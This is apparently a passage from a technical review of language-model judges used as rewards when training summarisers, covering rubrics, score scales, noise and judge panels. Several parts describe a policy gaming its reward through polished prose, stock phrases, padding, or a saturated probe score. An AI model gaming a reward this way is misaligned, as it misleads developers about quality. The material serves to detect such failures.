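Lee and colleagues note that the judge's 78% agreement with human annotators compares well with the 73–77% agreement among people on this dataset. But they tested the judge only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident, which were probably easier than average.

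There is less evidence on whether it helps to describe what each score means. The FeedSum comparison can't test this because its prompts don't include such descriptions. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of 65 studies, reports stronger agreement when models had a detailed scoring rubric and sample essays. This supports describing each score, but the studies also differed in their models, essays and raters, and marking an essay is a different task from checking a summary against its source.

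Clearer rubric wording can also make judges agree more with one another without bringing them closer to human ratings. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which rubrics were clarified without using human ratings. On SummEval, the judges agreed more with one another, but their agreement with the experts changed by only −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). A developer who revises a rubric until several judges give the same scores may only have led them to the same misreading.

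### Criteria that combine two demands

For the three ratings, Song and colleagues used a conciseness prompt that requires a summary to convey the essential content and avoid unnecessary elaboration. A short summary that omits the main point meets only the second requirement. The prompt doesn't specify which requirement should count for more. If the judge gives such a summary a low conciseness rating, the omission is penalised twice, because completeness also covers it.

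A criterion that combines several demands hides trade-offs between them. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had people rate summaries by human writers and by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on four criteria. On a five-point scale, the human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries for informativeness and faithfulness. For coherence, GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers. Language-model judges also favoured the human writers more on content than on form. If a single criterion asked for an "informative, readable" summary, a policy could raise its score by polishing the prose without adding the missing content.

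### One rubric for all documents or one for each

A fixed rubric can include a criterion for whether a summary covers the main findings, but it can't list the findings of each document. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same point about peer review in *ACTREVIEW*, arguing that generic criteria cannot specify which evidence or experiment matters in a particular paper. They instead have a model write a rubric for each case, using reference answers and a varied sample of the policy's outputs, and freeze it before reinforcement learning begins.

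However, generated rubrics can do harm. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as a judge of paired answers on two benchmarks. JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and PPE has about 10,000 pairs with human preferences from a public chatbot site.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
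|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Generated from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Generated from the question and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined in several rounds | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Rubrics written from the question alone lowered the judge's accuracy on JudgeBench to below chance. Shen and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria that add noise or distract the judge. Noise alone would leave accuracy near 50%, though, so either some criteria favoured the worse answer or ties counted as errors. Showing the rubric writer sample answers solved the problem on JudgeBench but not on PPE, where the judge still did better with no rubric.

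The refinement starts from eight sample answers. If more than two of them satisfy a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that nearly every answer passes can't separate good answers from bad. Further steps remove overlapping criteria and any on which outputs from a weak model, Llama3-8B, score higher than those from GPT-4o. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. A final step reduces the weight of criteria whose scores tend to be correlated, but even with equal weights the refined rubrics reached 70.0% on JudgeBench.

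These tasks were not summarisation, where removing criteria on which the weaker model scores higher would need care. That step assumes that the stronger model writes better text in every respect. When *FineSurE* scored summaries by eight models, GPT-4o's were less faithful and less complete than those of the older GPT-3.5-turbo, so a filter based on that pair could remove a good faithfulness criterion.

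Key-fact checking is a compromise between the two kinds of rubric. Its three criteria stay the same for every document and only the list of facts changes, so the rubric writer has fewer chances to make a mistake. It seems the safest choice for summaries on current evidence, provided that someone checks the list against the source.

### Deliberately corrupted summaries

Correlations don't show which errors a judge detects. Researchers can test this by planting a known error in a sound summary and comparing the ratings before and after. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) planted eight kinds of error in news summaries and tested Themis (8 billion parameters) and Prometheus (7 billion), two judges trained specifically to rate text.

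Both judges gave their lowest ratings to summaries with wrong names or with negated or reversed statements, typically a 2 from Themis and a 1 from Prometheus. Themis gave its highest ratings, typically a 4, to summaries with tense errors. Its ratings for the other five kinds of error clustered around 3, so wrong numbers and dates scored about the same as spelling mistakes. A faithfulness reward with that pattern would reward the summariser about as much for fixing a typo as for fixing a false date.

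Vasava and Jiang kept only pairs in which the rating changed, so the test measures how severely the judges rated errors, not how often they detected them. General-purpose judges with a written rubric may also behave differently from the two judges tested.

Judges also appear to struggle with faithfulness when errors occur naturally. Cong and colleagues measured how far individual ratings differed from what a statistical model predicted from the summary's quality, the rater's severity and the criterion. Using each panel's median as the threshold, they classed 75% of the faithfulness cases as hard for the judges, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the judges and 57% for people. The judges had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

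A developer can run a similar test on any judge without human raters. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes five corruptions that a simple program can make: cutting off the end of a text, shuffling its sentences, changing numbers, deleting names and repeating sentences. Repeating sentences is especially useful for testing a judge whose scores will be used as a reward, because it makes the text longer but worse, and a judge that prefers the repeated version is rewarding length.

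All these tests, including the ones with planted errors, use summaries that nobody wrote to score well with the judge. Suppose a stock phrase adds two undeserved points to a summary's rating but occurs in only one summary in a thousand. If ratings otherwise have a standard deviation of one point, the phrase adds 0.004 to their variance of 1, too little for a correlation with human ratings to reveal. But a policy trained on those ratings can learn to use the phrase in every summary.

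## Scale experiments: the range, direction and reading of the score

Even with a well-worded rubric, researchers have to choose a scale for the judge's scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that researchers testing judges on SummEval have used scales as different as 1–3 and 1–100, although the people who rated those summaries used 1–5. The choice matters because judges' ratings shift with the scale, so a judge that gives a summary 4 out of 5 won't necessarily give it 80 out of 100.

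### Ratings out of 5, 10 and 100

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six language models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, and twelve graduate students rate the same texts on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The texts came from SummEval and five other benchmarks, which cover sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices, truthfulness and general instructions. All raters could use fractions, so a rating out of 5 could be as precise as one out of 100. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the scale's range rather than its number of levels.

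The measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than between raters. Unlike Spearman's correlation, which compares only rankings, it requires raters to give the same numbers. Suppose people give three summaries 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5. The rankings match, so Spearman's correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation is only 0.67 because the judge scores each summary one point higher than people do.

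The table compares the average score from the six judges with the average score from the twelve people. The last column gives the typical distance between the two averages as a share of the scale.

| Scale | Agreement, all six benchmarks | Agreement, SummEval | Average gap, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 10.0% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.463 | 12.0% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 9.7% |

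The 0–5 scale agreed most closely with people overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The 0–10 scale agreed least on five benchmarks and most on the sixth, general instructions. There is no obvious reason for this order, since the 0–100 scale should have done worst if large numbers were the problem.

The human comparison used only 25 texts per benchmark, too few to establish small differences. An ordinary correlation of 0.58 from 25 summaries has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.79. Comparisons between the three scales are somewhat more precise than this interval implies, because all three were tested on the same texts. Even so, the gap between 0.582 and 0.567 is not evidence of a real difference, and the lower figure for 0–10 is only weak evidence of one.

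The intraclass correlation also penalises a judge that scores every summary too high by the same amount. This error cancels out in best-of-n and GRPO, but it would matter for DPO if the developer accepted every summary above a fixed score.

Changing the scale is unlikely to fix the judges' worst mistakes. One SummEval article says that Bayern Munich's manager, Pep Guardiola, tore his trousers during a match against Porto. A summary of it wrongly said that a rival manager had torn his trousers too. On average, people rated the summary 1.69 out of 5, while the judges rated it 4.10.

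Li and colleagues also checked whether each judge's scores agreed across the three scales, this time using all the texts. With every score converted to a 0–1 range, average agreement was 0.958 on moral choices and 0.949 on toxic language. On SummEval it was lower and varied by judge, at 0.895 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.678 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.597 for Mistral-7B. Some of that disagreement is probably chance, because the judges' answers were partly random and some scores would have changed on a repeat run with the same scale.

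Renumbering a scale can change how well a judge's scores correlate with human ratings, even when the number of levels stays the same. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports this effect on SummEval for five-point scales numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. A developer who changes the scale should therefore check the judge against human ratings again.

### Making 1 the best score

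A judge could give a summary a 4 by applying the rubric, or partly because language models tend to write 4 when asked for a rating. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by keeping the criteria the same but reversing the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor. If a judge follows the rubric, a summary it scores 4 on the usual scale should get a 2 on the reversed one. Subtracting a reversed score from 6 converts it to the usual scale.

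Judges don't always repeat their scores when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues also ran the normal rubric twice. They counted how often the two normal scores matched exactly, then how often a normal score matched a reversed score after conversion. The difference between these rates is the effect of reversal beyond ordinary inconsistency. The table shows results for four of the seven judges on SummEval, where each summary received scores for coherence, consistency (faithfulness to the source) and relevance.

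| Judge | Normal rubric twice | Normal and reversed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

Gemma gave almost identical scores on repeated runs, but its scores changed far more than GPT-5.4's when the scale was reversed, so repeatability was no guide to robustness. Larger models weren't reliably more robust either. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was more sensitive than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the study's five benchmarks.

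The judges mostly followed the rubric. Averaging scores from the normal and reversed scales slightly raised agreement with human ratings for six of the seven judges. If a judge had ignored the reversal and kept writing the same numbers, its converted scores would have mirrored its normal ones, and every summary would have averaged 3. The numbers themselves still influenced a minority of scores, and a large minority for GPT-4o mini.

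For six of the seven judges, the effect was smallest for consistency and largest for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier when they can check a criterion against something external, such as the source text. This fits the human comparisons, in which checkable criteria had an advantage, but the seventh judge, GPT-5.4, showed its largest effect on consistency.

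Averaging scores from the normal and reversed scales is a possible correction for a judge's preference for certain numbers, but it should be compared with averaging two normal scores, since any two scorings tend to beat one. When Kim and colleagues made this comparison for four open-weight judges on SummEval, averaging both directions had no clear advantage for three and was slightly worse for Gemma. The reversal test is therefore more useful for choosing a judge than for correcting one. It also can't show how much harm a preference for certain numbers would do in training, which depends on whether it shifts the scores of all summaries of an article equally.

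### Four ways to read a score

The simplest way to read the score is to have the judge write a number, such as "4", and extract it with a program. This works with any judge, but the program needs a rule for answers it can't parse, and the score reflects only the rating the judge happened to write.

A second method asks a yes-or-no question about one criterion. The program can use the written answer as 1 or 0, or it can read the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two words before it writes either. The score is then

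$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. The calculation excludes the remaining 0.2, which is the probability of all other words.

The same idea works for ratings. In direct-RLAIF, Lee and colleagues ask for a score from 1 to 10, where 1 is "awful" and 10 is "perfect", with no description of the scores in between. The prompt ends just before the number. The program reads the probability of each possible score, rescales the ten probabilities so that they add up to 1, and takes the weighted mean:

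$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

where $x$ is the source and $y$ the summary. Suppose the judge gives one summary a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8. For another summary, the chances are 60% for a 7, 30% for a 6 and 10% for a 5. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but the weighted means are 7.4 and 6.5. Rescaled linearly to run from −1 to 1, they become rewards of 0.42 and 0.22. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general argument that taking only the most likely rating discards this difference.

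The weighted mean usually does better in tests too. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), it was more accurate than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the mean was used, judges were more accurate without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. One plausible explanation is that a judge that has already written reasoning in support of a 7 puts nearly all its probability on 7, so the mean barely differs from the most likely rating. Lee and colleagues found a small benefit from reasoning, but their judge chose between two summaries instead of rating them.

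Even without reasoning, a judge can put close to 100% of its probability on one rating, as *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) reports for a judge rating SummEval summaries. The paper's remedy was to flatten the probabilities strongly before taking the mean, which gives unlikely ratings much more weight. This makes small differences between scores easier to see, whether or not they reflect differences in quality.

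The fourth method uses a probe instead of the judge's written output. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a verdict from one of these lists, while the judge stays unchanged. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the list at the last token of a prompt containing the question, the response and one criterion. The probe returns the probability that the response meets the criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of these probabilities over the rubric.

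### Small judges compared

Xie and colleagues used science questions and general prompts to compare written verdicts, yes-or-no probabilities and probes, so applying their results to summaries is an inference. The judges were Qwen3 models of four sizes, and GPT-4o's verdicts were the standard. They measured weighted accuracy on the general prompts and, on the science questions, an F1 score averaged over met and unmet criteria.

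| Judge | Reading | General prompts | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Written verdict | 0.518 | 0.443 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Yes/no probability | 0.766 | 0.449 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Probe | 0.875 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3 8B | Written verdict | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes/no probability | 0.907 | 0.756 |
| Qwen3 8B | Probe | 0.914 | 0.864 |

The probe had the highest agreement at both sizes, and the choice of reading mattered more for the smaller judge. On the science questions, 33.7% of the 1.7B judge's written verdicts marked a criterion as met when GPT-4o marked it as unmet, compared with 6.7% for the probe. For example, one criterion required an answer about stars to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The response said only that hydrogen fuses into helium, but the written verdict was that it met the criterion.

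The comparison favours the probe because, unlike the other two methods, it was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. When Xie and colleagues trained the whole 1.7B model on those verdicts, its written answers reached 0.902 on general prompts, better than the original model's probe, and 0.708 on science. Some of the probe's lead therefore comes from learning GPT-4o's standards, and it learns GPT-4o's mistakes as well.

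They then used some of the judges as GRPO rewards for a 4-billion-parameter model on science questions, changing only the judge between runs. GPT-4o scored the resulting policies on 100 new questions. The last two columns describe the rewards in eight groups of four responses sampled at the end of the comparison.

| Reward judge | Policy's score | Average reward | Standard deviation within a group |
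|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, probe | 0.643 | 0.911 | 0.032 |
| 8B, written verdict | 0.594 | 0.706 | 0.102 |
| 8B, probe | 0.506 | 1.000 | 0.0005 |

The untrained policy scored 0.232, so all three rewards helped. The intervals for the first two policies overlap widely, so it is safer to say that the small probe matched the larger judge than that it beat it. Scoring with the probe took 2.3 hours of judge time, compared with 25 hours for the 8B judge's written verdicts, partly because the probe uses a smaller model. The GPT-4o labels needed to train the probe cost about $2.43. The full training run was only about 20% shorter, because the policy still had to write its responses and learn from them. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy on yes-or-no probabilities.

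### Bunching, ties and spare digits

The 8B probe had the highest agreement with GPT-4o but trained the worst of the three policies. It scored all four responses above 0.95 in every sampled group. Xie and colleagues suggest that such rewards left GRPO little to learn from. But GRPO magnifies even tiny differences, so the more likely problem is that these differences had little to do with quality. The tightly grouped scores may also be a result of training rather than the reason it went badly, since the policy had been trained for 800 steps to raise this probe's score. An average reward of 1.000 and an outside score of 0.506 would fit that explanation.

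Ratings of summaries also cluster around a few values. When Song and colleagues asked Llama3-8B for one overall rating from 1 to 5, it gave most summaries a 3 or a 4, whichever system had written them. The larger Llama3-70B rarely rated summaries by modern language models below 4. A judge therefore uses only about two of the five levels for summaries written by a modern policy, so ties are common.

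Song and colleagues got a much wider spread from the percentages based on checks of sentences and key facts. These percentages also move in steps, but the extra levels come from extra decisions by the judge. With five key facts, completeness can take only six values, and each step up means that the summary conveys one more fact.

Asking for a rating out of 100 gives a judge more scores to choose from, but it mainly uses a few of them. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) examined 64,000 such ratings and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 favoured round numbers when they rated summaries, with peaks at 60, 70, 80 and 90 and smaller ones at numbers such as 75 and 85. An occasional 83 will still separate one summary from another scored 85, and GRPO will then train the summariser towards the higher-scoring one. Whether that preference is justified depends on whether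 the judge would give the same two scores, in the same order, if asked again.

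## Repeat-scoring studies: agreement of the judge with itself and with others

Researchers measure how much a judge's scores depend on chance by giving it the same summary several times, with the same prompt and settings, and comparing the scores. The scores can differ because a language model normally picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word.

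The simplest measure is the exact repeat rate, the share of summaries that get the same score in every run. It flatters a judge that gives almost every summary the same score. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two runs on the same summary, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two scores picked at random from the whole set. Alpha is 1 if the runs always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance. Researchers usually treat 0.8 as good and about 0.67 as the lowest acceptable. Every mismatch counts equally for pass-or-fail verdicts, while larger gaps count more for ratings.

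Suppose two runs give the same verdict on 94% of summaries. If the judge passes half of all summaries, random pairs of verdicts would differ 50% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.5 = 0.88. If it passes 95% of them, random pairs would differ only 9.5% of the time, and alpha falls to 0.37. At that pass rate, a summary that fails in one run fails in the other only 40% of the time, so most failures are due to chance.

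### Repeat scoring of summaries

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each at a temperature of 0.6. On SummaC, which combines six datasets, the judges decided whether each summary was factually consistent with its source. The table also gives their balanced accuracy against human labels.

| Judge | Alpha over three runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no random sampling |
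|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning did not make the verdicts more repeatable. The prompt may have contributed to the variation because it listed missing key points among the inconsistencies. Every summary leaves something out, so the judge had to decide each time whether an omission was serious enough to count.

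Repeatability also depended on the criterion. On SummEval, DeepSeek and Qwen were highly repeatable for coherence and consistency, but all three judges had low alphas for fluency. If the judges gave most summaries the same fluency rating, chance agreement would be high and a few changed ratings would produce a low alpha. On MT-Bench, where judges compare two chatbot conversations, alpha ranged from 0.265 to 0.563. Qwen, the most repeatable judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the pairs.

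Averaging over many texts hides much of this variation. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini score 200 outputs per task ten times each for *MÖVE*, a benchmark of 39 language models for German public administration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 95% confidence interval for the average score was 0.009 wide for factual correctness and 0.014 for faithfulness. The 39 models' overall summarisation scores ran from 0.46 to 0.78, so neighbours in the ranking were about 0.008 apart on average. Dalerci and colleagues conclude that such averages can sort models into broad tiers but can't reliably rank models whose scores are close.

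### Why similar summaries are harder to score

GRPO compares the scores of individual summaries, so the judge's noise isn't averaged out as it is in a mean over 200 texts. In the German benchmark, the faithfulness score of a single text varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.043. That matters little when one summary deserves 0.3 and another 0.9. But if four summaries by the same model deserve 0.80, 0.83, 0.87 and 0.90, the standard deviation of those scores is 0.038, which is smaller than the noise.

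*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models this problem for GRPO. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that a summary one standard deviation above its group's average gets a positive advantage works out as

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_\varepsilon\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of the true scores in the group, $\sigma_\varepsilon$ that of the random error, $G$ the group size, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. In groups of eight, the probability is 98% if the error is half as large as the spread in quality, 86% if the two are equal, and 70% if the error is twice as large. The same judge can therefore be reliable early in training, when the summaries vary a lot, and unreliable later, when they are nearly alike.

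Even a judge with little random error can struggle to distinguish between similar outputs. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100, at temperature zero. The ratings correlated at 0.47 with reference scores supplied with the data, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 rated highest achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible ratings, and 67% of the pairs tied.

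One remedy is to show the judge several outputs at once. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 which of two answers was better, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The test included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, and the benefit did not extend to every best-of-4 test. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) compared scoring and ranking for groups of eight answers to questions that combine images and text. Over four rounds of assigning rewards, the average variance between rounds was 0.026 when the judge scored each answer separately and 0.016 when it ranked the correct answers together. Some of that drop may come from how ranks are converted to rewards rather than from steadier judgement.

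### Repeatable scores that people disagree with

A judge can give the same wrong score every time. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested this with 300 short answers from a small GPT-2 model. Nine people rated each answer from 0 to 100, and two judges small enough to run locally rated it three times with a rubric that described five score ranges.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
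|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat rate | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human rating | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average overrating, out of 100 | 23.0 | 9.5 |

The more repeatable judge agreed less with people and overrated the answers more. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain this, because their ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Averaging more runs wouldn't bring Llama's ratings much closer to the human ones, because its ratings of the same answer had an average standard deviation of 0.28 points but typically differed from the human rating by 28 points.

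The most repeatable format isn't necessarily the best for training either. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared three output formats for judges of medical and scientific answers: a verdict alone, a verdict followed by a critique, and a critique followed by a verdict. The verdict alone was the most repeatable over five calls. But when they trained small models with each format, the verdict followed by a critique did best in 12 of 16 comparisons and the verdict alone in three, though many of the differences were small.

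### When two judges disagree

Sumit, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization*, used two judges to check the same 1,000 Bangla summaries for hallucinations, statements that the source doesn't support. GPT-5.2 flagged none and gave an average faithfulness rating of 9.64 out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged hallucinations in 25.5% of the summaries and gave an average rating of 7.82.

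Five annotators then checked 100 summaries on which the judges agreed and 100 on which they disagreed, without knowing which judge had given which score. On the disputed summaries, the annotators agreed with Claude in 84% of cases and with GPT-5.2 in 38%. They could agree with both, so the figures add up to more than 100%. Claude's hallucination labels matched theirs 82% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.2. The annotators were co-authors and the sample was small, but the gap is large.

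GPT-5.2 gave all 1,000 summaries the same hallucination label. A label that never changes has a perfect exact repeat rate, but as a reward it would give GRPO no training signal.

Dalerci and colleagues found smaller but still substantial disagreement when GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 scored the same 200 texts per measure. Alpha between the judges was 0.55 for the factual correctness of summaries and 0.51 for the faithfulness of answers to a supplied text. Scores for the same text varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge, so chance explains only a small part of the disagreement.

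Differences in strictness explain more of the disagreement between judges. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest faithfulness score on 90% of the texts because it counted a causal link as faithful only if the link was explicit in the source, while Llama also accepted reasonable inferences. A uniform difference in strictness would cancel out in GRPO, but the judges also ranked the texts differently, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.55 for faithfulness. Choosing a judge therefore also means choosing a definition of faithfulness, which developers should state in the rubric.

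### What repeats, settings and panels can repair

Repeated scoring reduces only random error. On SummaC, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three and five runs on chatbot conversations. Accuracy rose by at most 1.1 points for Gemini 3 Flash but fell by 2.0 to 4.1 points for GPT-5.4 nano. The paper tested each set-up only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

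Setting the temperature to zero makes scores more repeatable but not more accurate. On SummaC, accuracy without random sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than in an average single run, which is within the usual variation between runs. Scores can also still vary at zero temperature, as Dalerci and colleagues found with GPT-4o mini even when they fixed the random seed. Newer judges can come close to giving identical scores. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same score in all three runs for 94% of responses in a test of harmful model behaviour, but alpha between it and a second judge was only 0.627.

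A high repeat rate at zero temperature may also be a poor guide to how consistently the judge scores during training, because the policy rarely writes exactly the same summary twice. Two summaries that differ by one harmless word can still get different scores, and rescoring either of them won't detect this inconsistency.

Probability-weighted scores remove the randomness of sampling a single rating, and need only one call to the judge. But if the judge writes its reasoning first, the reasoning can vary between runs and change the probabilities. Weighting also can't correct a judge that assigns high probability to the wrong rating.

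Of these methods, only a panel of different judges can reduce systematic error, and only where the judges' errors differ. Agreement between judges does not show that their errors differ. The two judges in Tiwari's study correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either did with people. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) suggests choosing judges that agree closely with one another, but this could just as easily select judges with the same bias. Its other suggestion, combining judges that disagree, is more promising.

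Combining judges by a simple average or vote often fails. In the *Autorubric* test, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the reference labels, GPT-5.4 nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. A majority vote of the three matched 57.1%, because the weaker judges could outvote the best one. In the Bangla study, averaging the two judges' hallucination rates gives 12.8%, which matches neither judge's rate.

Liu and colleagues tested panels as a GRPO reward by training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. They compared a plain average of the two judges' scores with one that gave more weight to the judge whose probabilities were more concentrated on one rating. In some runs, they also ignored any response on which the judges differed by more than 1.2 points on a five-point scale. They did this by giving the response the average reward of the rest of its group, so its advantage was zero.

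| Reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| The same, ignoring disputed responses | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence-weighted | 0.330 |
| The same, ignoring disputed responses | 0.364 |

Neither kind of average beat the best single judge until Liu and colleagues also removed the disputed responses. Removing them wasn't enough by itself, since it gave only 0.295 with whole-number ratings from DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini.

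The results were also erratic. On a 1,000-question subset, raising the threshold from 1.2 to 1.4 points lowered the Gemini and DeepSeek score from 0.330 to 0.273, although it affected only about 3% of responses. Differences between training runs probably account for much of the drop. Liu and colleagues also chose the threshold using questions from the same benchmark. On science questions, where they chose it on separate questions and trained five times, the best panel (0.412) did not score significantly higher than the best single judge (0.406).

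Ignoring disputed outputs is also risky for summaries, because when one judge correctly reports a hallucination and the other misses it, the rule discards the correct report. With the two judges in the Bangla study, this could have removed much of the useful evidence about faithfulness. It is safer to have people review the disputed summaries before training, and to change the judge or the rubric according to what they find.

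### Measuring judge noise before training

These studies suggest a procedure that a developer can complete before the first training step:

1. Take about 200 source documents and have the summariser write eight summaries of each, with the settings planned for training. Summaries from a public benchmark would vary too much.
2. Score every summary four times with the exact prompt, scale and program that will produce the reward. Calculate the exact repeat rate and alpha for each criterion.
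3. For the combined reward, calculate $w$, the average variance between scorings of the same summary. Then average each summary's $k$ scores and calculate $m$, the average variance of those means within a group. The share of the variance in single scores that is repeatable is

$$\frac{m - w/k}{m - w/k + w}$$

4. Count the tied pairs in each group and the groups in which every reward is equal. If six of eight summaries tie and the other two have different rewards, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, as Zhang and colleagues illustrate, but the group still provides some signal.
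5. Make harmless changes to some summaries, such as swapping a word for a synonym, and score them again.
6. Score everything once with a judge from another developer. Have people compare summaries of the same document, including some on which the judges agree, since shared errors are invisible in the disputed cases.

If $w$ is 0.0018, $m$ is 0.0020 and $k$ is 4, the repeatable share is 46%, so more than half of the variation within a group is noise. Averaging four scorings would raise the share to 78% but would take four times as many judge calls. The repeatable part still includes systematic error, so the procedure also needs the human comparisons.

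A repeat-scoring study of 200 documents takes 6,400 scores, about 4% of the 153,600 in the medical training runs described earlier. The study is small enough to repeat during training, as the summaries become more alike and the policy starts to write in ways that the first sample didn't include.

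## Fitting feature scores to human preferences

A judge with repeatable scores can still weigh the criteria differently from the people who will read the summaries. A plain average gives faithfulness, completeness and conciseness equal weight. To calibrate the weights instead, a developer collects pairs of outputs that people have compared, has the judge score both outputs on every criterion, and finds the weights that best predict which output people preferred.

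### Compositional preference models

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, did this for two kinds of text: chatbot replies, from a dataset called HH-RLHF, and answers that people had posted in online forums, from one called SHP. They took 20,000 examples from each. The method has four steps:

1. A prompted language model rates each response from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as helpfulness, factuality, readability and level of detail. Each feature has its own prompt, which describes only the two ends of the scale. The length of the response serves as a fourteenth feature.
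2. A program standardises each feature by subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. A feature whose ratings all fall between 7 and 9 then has the same spread as one that uses the whole scale.
3. For each pair, the program subtracts one response's standardised scores from the other's.
4. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the human choices from these differences. A penalty on large weights shrinks those of features that add little.

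The fitted model gives the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for the prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\sum_c \lambda_c \left[r_c(x, y_1) - r_c(x, y_2)\right]\right)$$

Here $r_c$ is the standardised score on feature $c$, $\lambda_c$ is that feature's weight, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in DPO. The sum is the difference between the two responses' weighted totals, so each response's total, $\sum_c \lambda_c r_c$, can serve as its reward.

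As an example with two features and invented weights, suppose ratings average 7 for faithfulness and 6 for conciseness, each with a standard deviation of 2.

| | Faithfulness | Conciseness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented weight | 0.8 | 0.3 | |
| Summary P: rating (standardised) | 9 (+1.0) | 5 (−0.5) | 0.65 |
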